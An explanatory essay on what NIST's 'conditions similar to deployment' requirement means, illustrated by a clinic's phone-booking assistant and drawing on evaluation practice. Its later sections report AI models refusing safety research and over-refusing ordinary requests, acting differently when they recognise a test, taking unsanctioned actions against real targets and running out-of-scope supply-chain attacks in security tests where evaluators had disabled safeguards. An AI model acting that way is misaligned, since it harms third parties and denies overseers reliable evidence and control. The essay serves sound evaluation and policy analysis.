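# What "conditions similar to deployment" means in AI risk frameworks, and how evaluators have tried to define it

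## The requirement and what its wording leaves open

Organisations usually test an AI system before they deploy it. They may run it on a stored set of questions, in a simulation, or with a few volunteers in an office. The system is then used elsewhere by other people, and it can do badly there even if it did well in the office. People who write guidance on AI risk have therefore asked for tests that resemble real use. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and technical standards, asks organisations to demonstrate a system's performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", but it does not explain what makes conditions similar.

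The phrase appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress required NIST to develop the framework under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but its use is voluntary. It is meant for organisations of every size and in every sector. Its core consists of four groups of tasks: Govern (assigning responsibilities and setting policy), Map (describing what the system is for and where it will be used), Measure (testing it) and Manage (acting on the findings). NIST divides each group into numbered items, and MEASURE 2.3 covers deployment conditions.

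### One model, two settings

Suppose a company trains a language model and tests it by typing questions in English and grading the typed answers. In these tests, the model has no tools, meaning outside software it can operate. A clinic then buys access to the model and uses it to answer the phone. Patients call and ask in Spanish to see a doctor. The model checks the clinic's calendar, offers a time and enters the booking.

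The company and the clinic use the same *model* (the trained network) in different *systems*. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. The company tested the model through a text box with almost nothing added. The clinic runs it with a page of instructions about opening hours, software that converts speech to text and back, and permission to write in a calendar.

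The *deployment setting* is the circumstances in which people use a system: who they are, what they want done, what language, type of input and tools they use, and what their surroundings are. The *test setting* is the same kinds of circumstances during the evaluation. The lists below describe both settings for the clinic.

| Circumstance | Test setting | Deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The company's testers | Patients and their relatives |
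| Task | Answering questions | Finding and booking an appointment |
| Language | English | Spanish |
| Input | Typed text | Speech over a telephone line |
| Tools | None | The clinic's calendar |
| Surroundings | An office | A kitchen, a bus, a waiting room |

The test and deployment settings differ in every row, yet the company could truthfully claim to have tested its model at length. *Deployment similarity* is how closely the test setting matches the deployment setting in the features that affect the result. The definition counts only those features because two settings always differ in some way. The testers and patients probably sat on different chairs, which is no reason to distrust the test, but a difference in language may well be.

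A related and older term is *external validity*, the degree to which a test result holds outside the setting in which someone obtained it. NIST uses the term in the framework, but with a narrower gloss: measures of accuracy should show that a system is "generalizable beyond the training conditions". A test can satisfy the narrower version and fail the broader one. If the company made sure that none of its English questions had appeared in the training data, its result does say something about performance beyond training. It says very little about Spanish telephone calls. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a definition of its own.)

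NIST calls these ways of assessing a system TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification commonly means checking that a system was built to its specification. Validation, in a definition NIST takes from the international standard ISO 9000, means confirming by objective evidence that the requirements "for a specific intended use or application" have been met. Validation in this sense is always for a particular use, so validating something else does not validate the clinic's assistant.

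### The wording and its neighbours

MEASURE 2.3 requires only that an organisation measure "AI system performance or assurance criteria" ("qualitatively or quantitatively"), show the result for conditions similar to the deployment setting, and document its measures.

Because the item uses "or" twice, an organisation can satisfy it with a written judgement and no numbers. The bracketed plural in "setting(s)" allows for a system that may be used in more than one place, but the item doesn't specify whether a tester must cover all of them. The results must also hold *for* similar conditions. Read strictly, that could allow an organisation to extend results from English text to Spanish speech through a good argument, without making any test calls.

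NIST lists two other requirements next to this one. Under MEASURE 2.4, organisations monitor how the system and its components behave in production, once real users have it. Under MEASURE 2.5, they show that "the AI system to be deployed" is valid and reliable, and document how far its performance can be expected to generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. For the clinic, 2.3 would cover the tests before the telephone line opens, and 2.4 would cover the calls afterwards. Under 2.5, someone would have to document that the evidence for the model comes from typed English.

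The three items depend on one another. A claim of validity under 2.5 applies to a particular use, so it needs evidence from similar conditions, which 2.3 covers. Monitoring under 2.4 checks whether the test conditions were similar enough, but only after patients have begun to call. If evaluators read 2.3 loosely, patients will therefore discover errors that testers would otherwise have found.

NIST acknowledges the gap in its list of obstacles to measuring risk, where it warns that measurements in a laboratory or other controlled environment may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. In explaining accuracy, it asks for realistic test sets "representative of conditions of expected use". NIST also asks organisations to describe both sides of the comparison. Under MAP 1.1 they document the settings in which they mean to deploy the system, including the types of users and what those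 users expect. Under MEASURE 2.1 they document test sets, metrics and testing tools. An organisation that did both properly would have something close to the two columns of the table above, but the framework has no rule for comparing them.

### The Playbook entry

NIST explains each item and suggests actions in a companion Playbook. In the entry for Measure 2.3, it first argues against relying on ordinary performance tests. These tests run on fixed data sets or in computer simulation, so they can only predict what happens to people in real surroundings, based on "an approximation of expected AI use". NIST concludes that, to manage risk properly, organisations need more direct information about how and under what conditions a deployed system affects people, who is most likely to be affected, and what the experience is like for them.

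This is a good argument, but it goes further than the advice that follows it. If the problem is that tests only approximate deployment, a closer approximation would reduce the problem without removing it, and only evidence from use would fully meet the demand. Yet the main suggestion on test conditions is to "measure AI systems prior to deployment in conditions similar to expected scenarios". This differs from the requirement in three ways. It specifies that testing happens before deployment. It calls for measurement *in* similar conditions, which rules out testing in different conditions and arguing that the results carry over. And it replaces "deployment setting(s)" with "expected scenarios". The Playbook keeps the word "similar" but doesn't explain what it means.

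The third change may even narrow the duty. A clinic does not expect its booking assistant to handle reports of chest pain, but someone will eventually call the booking line to make one. A tester who works from expected scenarios could leave that call out, even though it is among the circumstances in which people use the assistant.

Other suggestions in the entry are more useful. NIST advises testers to work with specialists in human factors and user experience, who can identify "notable characteristics in context of use" and turn them into test scenarios. For the clinic, these might be callers who interrupt, change their minds about the day, or hand the phone to a daughter. NIST also recommends regular tests in "non-optimized conditions", which would include a poor phone line, and measuring performance against ground truth in the deployment context. For the clinic, that means checking whether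 the appointment in the calendar is the one the patient asked for, however well phrased the answer was.

The last suggestion is to document the differences between the measurement setting and the deployment environment. This is probably NIST's most practical sentence on the subject, because an organisation can act on it without first settling what similarity is. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), includes it in a list of what the group regards as NIST's actionable instructions. The advice about conditions "similar to expected scenarios" is on the same list, but it is harder for a clinic to follow, because the clinic has to know when its test conditions are similar enough. Documenting the differences also does not limit how large they can be. The table above would satisfy the advice, even though the test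 it describes resembles the deployment in almost no respect.

NIST comes closer to a method in two other Playbook entries, but does not link either approach to 2.3. In the entry for 2.5, it tells organisations to define the operating conditions under which they will validate a system, establish its limits, and log attempts to use it beyond them. In the entry for 2.4, it tells them to compare measurements in production with those from before deployment, and to use statistical tests or expert judgement to assess how far the incoming cases have changed. The first approach could be developed into a definition of similarity based on listed conditions, and the second into one based on a measured distance.

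Under 2.5, it also recommends "testing scenarios that differ from the operational environment" as a way to find a system's limits. An engineer who floods the clinic's assistant with nonsense calls learns something about where it breaks, even if no such flood ever happens in deployment. The sensible reading of MEASURE 2.3 is that some tests, but not all, should resemble ordinary use, and that an organisation should base its claims about ordinary use on those tests.

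### How the phrase arose, and where the revision stands

NIST developed the framework through public drafts. The first, from March 2022, already had a Map item on documenting the setting of deployment. BSA, a software trade association, quoted the item in a chart comparing the draft with BSA's own framework. According to the chart, the item called for understanding and documenting the "setting in which the AI system will be deployed," along with the users and their expectations.

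By the second draft, of August 2022, NIST had tied measurement to that setting. MEASURE 2.3 read almost as it does now, except that it began with "system performance" instead of "AI system performance". The items after it changed more. In the draft, validity came next, as item 2.4, and concerned the "deployed product". In the final version, validity is item 2.5, after the monitoring item, and concerns the system "to be deployed". This moved the demonstration of validity to before launch, when the only evidence comes from imitated conditions, so the quality of the imitation became more important.

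NIST had a natural occasion to say more in July 2024, when it published a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. A profile is an application of the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. This one is long: Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, put it at more than 200 suggested actions across twelve categories of risk. Four of the actions fall under MEASURE 2.3, as the compliance catalogue myctrl.tools' *Measure 2* reproduces them:

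- Consider how a baseline model performs on suites of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) when choosing a model to fine-tune, that is, to train further for a purpose.
- Check claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods.
- Share the results of tests before deployment with the relevant people.
- Use a purpose-built testing environment, such as NIST's own Dioptra, for empirical evaluation.

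These actions are all reasonable, but none of them helps make test conditions similar to deployment. Benchmarks for a baseline model are very different from the clinic's phone calls. Empirical validation concerns the method, and a company can apply an excellent method in the wrong setting. Miller describes Dioptra as a platform for measuring how certain attacks degrade a system's performance. Those measurements are useful for a system connected to a calendar full of patients' names, but a purpose-built test environment is not where the system will be used. The company in the example could carry out all four actions without ever testing its system in Spanish.

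NIST is now revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which does not list a draft of the new text. Part of the instruction to revise it came from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, NIST reports, directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these concerns test conditions, so that instruction neither requires NIST to change MEASURE 2.3 nor prevents it from doing so. NIST will update the Playbook once the revised framework is finished.

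The vocabulary may change. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a September 2026 executive order under which federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has announced that it is adjusting its communications. Agencies do not have to change historical documents under the order, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

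Two other NIST projects could add more detail. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile meant to point operators to specific practices. It has also begun drafting separate guidance on testing, including a guide to automated benchmarks (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*).

### Other voluntary frameworks

Other frameworks leave the same gap as NIST's. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has a control under which the organisation defines and documents its verification and validation measures and specifies criteria for using them. This leaves the choice of test conditions entirely to the organisation. The code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in their Hiroshima process, also in 2023, calls on developers of advanced systems to test in secure environments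 before and during deployment, using a mixture of internal and external methods. Secure environments are sensible for testing dangerous capabilities, but they can make the test less like deployment because a sealed laboratory has no patients and often no working calendar.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) comes closest to MEASURE 2.3. It advises testing agents in realistic environments, which is more specific than the ISO control. The advice suits the clinic because its assistant can do harm by writing in the calendar as well as by misinforming a caller. But "realistic", like "similar", is open to interpretation. After reading all four texts, the clinic would still have to decide for itself whether a simulated calendar, or an actor reading from a Spanish script, was realistic enough.

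### Four questions inside one phrase

To apply the standard "conditions similar to deployment," a tester has to answer four separate questions, and two careful testers could answer each of them differently.

MEASURE 2.3 leaves open which version of a system should be tested. It refers to an "AI system", without the words "to be deployed" that NIST uses in 2.5. The model's developer, the firm that adds the voice software and the clinic each have something that could be called the system, and each version can behave differently. After updates, the version that passed in March may not be the one that answers the telephone in June. Some evaluators also remove a model's safeguards or practise *elicitation*, which is deliberate work to bring out the most that a model can do. They are then testing a version that no patient will use, which is appropriate for some purposes.

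"Deployment" could mean the use the developer intends, the use that actually occurs, or the worst use that is reasonably foreseeable. NIST acknowledges that developers often do not know how others will use what they build, and that deployers may not notice that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. The company in the example could have tested faithfully for the customers it had in mind, who typed in English. NIST also says that a robust system should limit harm even in uses nobody anticipated. No finite set of tests can cover all such uses, but if "deployment" means only the intended use, the requirement protects patients only in the situations the developer thought of.

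The requirement doesn't specify which features of the test must match deployment. The clinic's table lists six, but it could also have included the caller's age, the time of day, the length of the call and the brand of the telephone. Only features that affect the result matter, and finding out which ones do can require testing in the deployment conditions themselves. To learn whether language affects the result, for example, someone has to test in both English and Spanish, and after that there is no need to argue that the two are similar. Testers can instead draw on experiments on other systems, the experts whom NIST recommends consulting, or monitoring of earlier deployments. This evidence also comes from other settings, so its external validity is in question too, though the problem is usually milder.

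MEASURE 2.3 doesn't set a threshold for how similar test conditions must be to deployment conditions, or a unit for measuring the similarity. One of the questions NIST lists that organisations can document under this item is how much distribution shift (a difference between the mix of cases in the test and the mix met in use) is acceptable. NIST leaves each organisation to decide the amount.

No single degree of closeness to real use seems right for every test, because the closeness needed depends on how far the test's error rate is below the highest tolerable rate. Suppose the clinic will accept two wrong bookings in every hundred calls. If the test produced one error in a thousand, performance in use could be twenty times worse before it reached the limit, and a rough imitation of the telephone line might be enough. If the test produced 1.5 errors in a hundred, performance could worsen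 by only one third before reaching the limit, and the clinic would need a test very much like a real call. The closeness needed also depends on the stakes, because a clinic will accept more wrong appointment times than disclosures of one patient's visit to another patient.

The framework contains most of what such a reading needs. Under MAP 1.5, organisations determine and document their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are ready to bear. Under MEASURE 2.6, they show that the remaining risk does not exceed it. One could then call test conditions similar if their remaining differences from deployment could not plausibly push the risk above the documented tolerance. NIST does not draw this connection. Even with this definition, someone must still estimate how much harm each difference could do, but the clinic would at least know what the estimate is for.

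A test can also be too close to deployment. The most similar test is a real call from a real patient, but that is already deployment, and a mistake could harm the patient. NIST acknowledges in the Playbook that it is often difficult and sometimes impossible to collect data or run evaluations that reflect the full range of a system's operation. So "as similar as possible" would be a poor standard too, at least unless it took into account who bears the risk of the test.

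### The case for an open wording, and the auditor's objection

NIST had a good reason to word the requirement loosely. It meant the framework to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so MEASURE 2.3 must serve both a bank that scores loan applications and a factory with a robot arm. Spoken language is vital in a clinic but irrelevant to the robot, whose performance may depend mainly on lighting and floor vibration. If a list of mandatory features covered every setting, most of it would be irrelevant to any one of them, and it would go out of date whenever developers gave models a new kind of input or tool. The same reasoning applies to thresholds. NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance because acceptable risk depends so heavily on context, and requiring a fixed degree of similarity would in effect prescribe one. NIST intends people who know a sector to fill these gaps by writing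 a profile for it.

An organisation that wants to do good work can do so under this wording, but an auditor needs a criterion for rejecting evidence from an organisation that doesn't. Suppose the company submits its English results and calls the conditions similar because its test questions, like the clinic's calls, were about appointments. The auditor may find this absurd, but MEASURE 2.3 contains nothing she can quote against it.

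Later documents that reuse the phrase have the same problem. One example is myctrl.tools' *AAT-10.12—AI TEVV Comparable Deployment Settings*, an entry in a catalogue of controls that companies can adopt and check themselves against. It repeats NIST's wording almost exactly, requiring mechanisms to evaluate performance "for conditions similar to deployment settings", though its title uses "comparable" instead of "similar". The control has a weight of 5, so a company can receive a score for meeting it, but the description doesn't explain how to tell whether the company has met it.

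A voluntary framework does not need auditors on its own, but voluntary texts tend to become tied to other obligations. Arnold & Porter discusses this in relation to a different document, the accord on frontier AI that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The firm observes that buyers can write voluntary commitments into contracts, and that over time such standards may come to be seen as prevailing industry practice, which would affect what counts as reasonable care. If the same happened to MEASURE 2.3, lawyers could end up arguing over the meaning of "similar" after something had gone wrong.

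The argument from generality explains why NIST could not list the features that must match, or say how closely, but not why it could not require each organisation to make its own list, give reasons for it, and say in advance what difference would be too great. Such a requirement would apply equally to the bank, the factory and the clinic. The Playbook's advice to document differences covers about half of it, and an auditor can already use that half. She can take the clinic's table, call the number, and confirm that the callers speak Spanish and that the assistant writes in the calendar. But she still cannot look up whether a table with a difference in each of its six rows means that the clinic has failed MEASURE 2.3.

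## Which version of the system and which kind of use

An auditor needs to know which version of the system the company tested, and what the testers were trying to do with it, to judge whether the tests resemble the clinic's use. An assistant that books appointments reliably for cooperative testers may also tell a caller when his neighbour is seeing the doctor, if he asks. The same model may do far more harmful things once an engineer has removed its refusals and connected it to other software. All of these uses can occur after release, so a tester could defend any of them as "similar to deployment".

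### Ordinary use, misuse and the worst case

A test of *ordinary use* imitates what most users do most of the time. For the clinic, testers would call in Spanish, ask to see a doctor and perhaps change their minds about the day. The test produces an error rate, which is useful to the clinic if the mix of test calls resembles the mix of real ones.

To test *foreseeable misuse*, testers do what some users will predictably try. One might pose as a patient's husband and ask when her next appointment is, while another might book every slot on Friday as a prank. A random sample of a few hundred calls might contain none like these, so testers have to write them. The tests measure how often the assistant gives way to such attempts, but testers still don't know how often users will make them.

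A *worst-case* test is meant to find the most harm a determined, skilled user could do with the model, which depends on the user's access. A caller can only talk to the clinic's assistant, whereas a customer of the company can write new instructions for the model and give it other tools. Someone who obtained a copy of the trained network could retrain it until it no longer refused any request. The worst case for the model is therefore much worse than the worst case for the clinic's assistant, and has little to do with how the clinic uses the model.

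### Tests that depart from deployment on purpose

Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, with the worst case in mind. OpenAI's policy on these capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, explains why Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. "With the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The level therefore describes what the model can do when someone has equipped it well, even if no customer equips it that way.

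A month earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced only that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. OpenAI tightened its internal controls without waiting for confirmation. A developer that works this way needs strong tests, because weak ones cannot rule out critical capabilities. A model that fails to break into a network in ten minutes with no tools might still succeed if given good tools and a week.

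This is why testers practise elicitation and sometimes switch off safeguards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers both. The Code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but providers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, they commit to adapting the model's computing time, tools and instructions, and to retraining it where necessary, so that tests don't understate what the model can do. Where appropriate, evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which follows requests without the usual refusals.

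But providers who follow the Code have to test more than the worst case. They have to match both the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. They also report the risks twice, once with safeguards in place and once with the model fully elicited. The difference shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards.

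The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also removes safeguards. OpenAI reports that in cyber tests in July 2026, AISI disabled the model's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block harmful cyber activity, to measure its underlying capability. AISI also enabled live internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. With this access, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Customers could not buy either of the models involved in the configurations that AISI tested. When AISI later ran a harder test, it kept the internet off, which made the test safer but the attacker less realistic.

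Even within one system card, the tests differ in what they imitate. OpenAI's card for Astra includes these:

| Test | Use it imitates | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Difficult conversations like those in real traffic | System-level safeguards off |
| Tests for users under 18 | Difficult cases involving teenagers | Protections for under-18s on |
| Jailbreak tests | Deliberate attempts to get round refusals | Production safeguards off |

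OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing without system-level safeguards probably raises the measured rates further. A clinic could not use these rates to predict errors in its own calls, even though the test conversations resemble ones that real users had.

### When a pass in a strong test covers a weaker deployment

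Deployers would still like to use these results. If a model behaved acceptably when experts tried their hardest to make it misbehave, it seems safe to assume that it will behave acceptably for patients. This argument has three premises, in which *e* is the level of elicitation and *R(e)* is the risk at that level, such as the share of sessions that end in harm.

1. In the test, at level *e*<sub>test</sub>, the risk was no higher than the tolerable limit *L*.
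2. Nobody in deployment will reach a level above *e*<sub>test</sub>.
3. The risk never falls as elicitation rises.

It follows that *R(e)* ≤ *R(e*<sub>test</sub>*)* ≤ *L* at every level reached in deployment. This conclusion depends on the last premise, because without it the risk could be low at the top of the scale but higher at the lower levels that patients encounter. The reverse does not hold, since a model that fails the strong test may still be safe enough in a weaker setting.

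Treating elicitation as a single scale is a simplification, because testers change tools, instructions, computing time and safeguards separately. A test can therefore be stronger than deployment in one respect and weaker in another. The argument works best when the test is at least as strong as deployment in every respect that matters.

For capabilities, the assumption that risk never falls is usually reasonable. A model that can do something with two tools can normally do it with five, since it can ignore the other three. Scores sometimes drop, for instance when retraining damages a skill, but testers can try several configurations and keep the best result.

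With capabilities, it is harder to be sure that nobody will get more out of a model than the testers did. In late 2026, AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even Sol's failures may not show that it is safe, because AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Earlier in the year, AISI had found that raising the limit on computing power in agent tests changes the capability they measure. A model's failure in such a test is therefore reassuring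 only about attackers who are no better equipped than the testers, and attackers' equipment improves after the test is over. Providers who follow the European code add a safety margin partly for this reason.

Zero Energy also shows how hard it is to rank a test as simply stronger or weaker than real conditions. The models ran without their safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. No security team was watching, and some Windows protections were off. These advantages make the two Astra models' successes harder to apply to a real company, but they also make Sol's failures more informative, since Sol failed despite them. But the network had no real users and none of the old, neglected machines that many organisations keep, so Sol might have found an easier way into a real network.

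A model's *tendency* to misbehave, meaning what it does without being asked, is different from its capability, and there is no obvious reason why it should rise with elicitation. A version retrained to refuse nothing might help a criminal more readily and yet keep more closely to the limits in its instructions. A safeguard might even provoke misbehaviour if the model looks for a way round it, and a tester who had switched the safeguard off would never see that. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. These effects may turn out to be rare, but the argument holds only if they are absent. Testers can check by running the same scenarios on several versions of the system, including the one that customers will get.

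The assumption can fail for everyday errors, because elicitation often reduces mistakes. An expert writes careful instructions, gives the model plenty of computing time, and may keep the best of several answers. Suppose the company measured one wrong booking in 1,000 under these conditions, but the clinic sees 30 in 1,000 when hurried patients use the system. The stronger test would have understated the clinic's risk by a factor of 30.

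Safeguards can also cause errors in everyday use. A woman calls the clinic because she has taken too many tablets, and a filter that blocks talk of overdoses stops the assistant from helping her. The same call goes perfectly in a test with the filter off. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals of legitimate requests alongside harmful answers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, some Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time in tests for false statements, which sharply limited their usefulness. A refusal may count as a success in such a test, but on a booking line it leaves a patient without an appointment. Both firms called the tests artificial, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figure is weak evidence of refusal rates today, though it shows how large this kind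 of error can get.

So the clinic could reasonably rely on the developer's worst-case tests as evidence of whether the model can help someone attack a network. But to check for wrong bookings and needless refusals, it has to test the system its patients will call, with the safeguards on.

### What the European code counts as a model, and as a similar one

Since developers test so many versions, a framework needs some rule about which of them a result belongs to. The European Commission's code has one in its glossary. There, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely), and a single model can have many versions. The versions may differ in their fine-tuning, in the tools they can use, or in their safeguards. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk,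 including:

- the most advanced versions
- the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards
- the versions in wide use.

The Code's use of "model" covers more than the trained network. In the sense used for the clinic, a version with calendar access and one without it are two systems built on one model. The Code counts them as versions of one "model" for which the provider is responsible. The company could not satisfy the Code by testing only the version that customers can buy, or only a stripped-down version in the laboratory. Where the Code compares one model with another, however, "model" means a single version. Otherwise a provider could compare the safest version of one model with the riskiest version of another.

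The entry for "similar model" defines it as a general-purpose model "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on the information available to the provider. Propensities are tendencies, and affordances are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools. The definition compares models, so it doesn't settle when two sets of conditions are similar, as MEASURE 2.3 requires them to be. "Materially" also leaves about as much room for judgement as NIST's "similar" does.

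The term is still useful because of how the Code uses it elsewhere. When providers match a test to expected use, they have to consider how people already use similar models, if they know of such uses and cannot exclude them for their own. If other companies' models were already answering telephones in clinics, a provider could not easily claim that it had expected only typed English. Appointment booking is not itself a systemic risk, so the Code would not require a test of wrong bookings, but a voluntary framework could apply the same rule to ordinary risks.

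The Code also has a stricter test for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the provider has already assessed. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And the provider must not know of any difference in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. A model that meets these conditions does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. The conditions still depend partly on judgement, but an auditor could reject a claim by pointing to a higher score or a new tool.

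### Early checkpoints and later updates

Evaluators who want to influence a release have to test before it happens, often on a checkpoint, or snapshot, of the model saved during development. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but the snapshot often refused to take part in such research. Further training could change this behavior before release, so evaluators need to check the result again on the released version.

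Careful testing takes time, which makes it harder to release the same version that was tested. Under the European code, an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, or about a month. Unless the developer leaves the model unchanged for that month, the released version will differ slightly from the one the evaluators tested. Testing earlier gives the developer more time to fix faults, but every fix makes the final version differ more from the tested one.

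Even the name of a released model may not identify a single version. In the Astra system card, OpenAI notes that the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. That makes the comparison more current, but a clinic that adopted GPT-5.6 Sol at launch cannot assume that the scores describe its assistant.

The system around a model can change even faster. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of Astra answering single requests would be weak evidence about an agent that runs continuously, even if the trained network were the same.

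Providers who follow the European code must update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to think a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Such grounds include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, and new ways of building the model into other systems. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. This duty depends on a judgement that the change matters, and many small updates may each seem harmless. The clinic could protect itself more simply by recording the exact version it tested and repeating a fixed set of calls after every update.

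### What AISI's September 2026 result means for a deployer

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a result that depends on nearly all of these choices. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult security exercises and recorded whether they attacked anything outside the permitted targets. A supply-chain attack tampers with someone else's software to reach its users. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra before its public release. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

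Astra had no access to real systems. Other language models simulated the results of every action, including replies from the outside developers whose software came under attack. AISI had a model write 100 scenarios based on recent incidents and told it what was likely to bring out the behaviour. Most began with a summary of earlier attempts at the exercise, all of which had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI ran each scenario five times and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which it thought would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

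The result does show that the tendency exists. AISI checked the prompts and concluded that they did not encourage the attacks. The comparison with Sol is informative too, because AISI put both models through the same kind of test, although Astra remarked more often that its surroundings might be simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference and do not know how much. (They tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios, so its zero is less certain.)

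The 29.2% figure is how often the model attacked in AISI's scenarios, not the share of a deployer's sessions that will end in an attack. To estimate that share, a deployer would have to multiply the figure by how often its sessions present a similar situation and how often its safeguards fail to stop an attack. If one session in 10,000 resembled the scenarios and the safeguards missed one attack in ten, about three sessions per million would end in an attack. AISI measured neither of those two rates, and they would differ greatly between a security firm and a clinic.

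The 29.2% rate could also have been higher with more time, because some runs ended before the model had finished an attack. AISI looked for only one kind of misbehaviour, in a limited range of scenarios. A model that never attacked software could still, for example, tell a patient's employer about her visit.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%), though with so few runs the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The clinic therefore has good reason to list exactly what the assistant may do in the calendar, and equally good reason not to depend on the list alone, since some attacks still occurred.

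OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company simulated its internal coding tasks and counted the more serious flags for misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks, compared with 29 attacks per 100 runs in AISI's scenarios. The results are compatible because OpenAI imitated its staff's everyday work and counted many kinds of behaviour, while AISI imitated a rare situation and counted one. Astra could behave better than Sol in routine work but worse when it is stuck on a hard problem that it could solve by forbidden means. A clinic choosing a model for its telephone line would want to know which test is closer to that use, but neither involves patients asking for appointments.

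## Testing in one language and deploying in another

Once the clinic knows which version of the system it will run, it can ask the company for test results on that version. The company will have tested it in English, but the patients speak Spanish. The company may argue that its results hold for Spanish calls too. To judge this claim, the clinic has to know how changing the language affects both the system and the test.

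### Why an English result may not carry over

Language models learn from text, and developers have far more of it in English than in any other language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that even French, which is relatively well supplied, makes up only 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training. Telugu is the world's 18th most spoken language, but Vij, Chua and colleagues found no large model with Telugu listed as a supported language. Spanish is much closer to French than to Telugu in the amount of text available, so the clinic can expect a milder problem.

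Software also splits text into *tokens* before a model processes it. Tokens are short strings that the developer chose before training because they were common in a sample of text. If the sample was mostly English, common English words get a token each, while words in other languages tend to break into several. "Appointment" might be one token and *reprogramármela* ("to reschedule it for me") five or six. The same request then takes longer to process, so a caller may notice a pause, and the model has to work out the meaning from fragments.

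After this general training, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They rarely do this outside English, and then only in a handful of languages with plenty of data, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum cites early evidence that safety gets worse outside English, but considers it unclear whether the model, the filters around it, or both are at fault. It therefore wants evaluators to test the model and the finished product separately. The clinic has the same reason to test both, because a filter that catches an English caller's mention of an overdose may miss a Spanish one.

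A test might not work equally well in both languages even if the system does, because translation can make an item easier, harder or meaningless. Vij and colleagues describe a prompt that asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy", a more innocent request. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translated prompt had changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused because it did not recognise the word as English.

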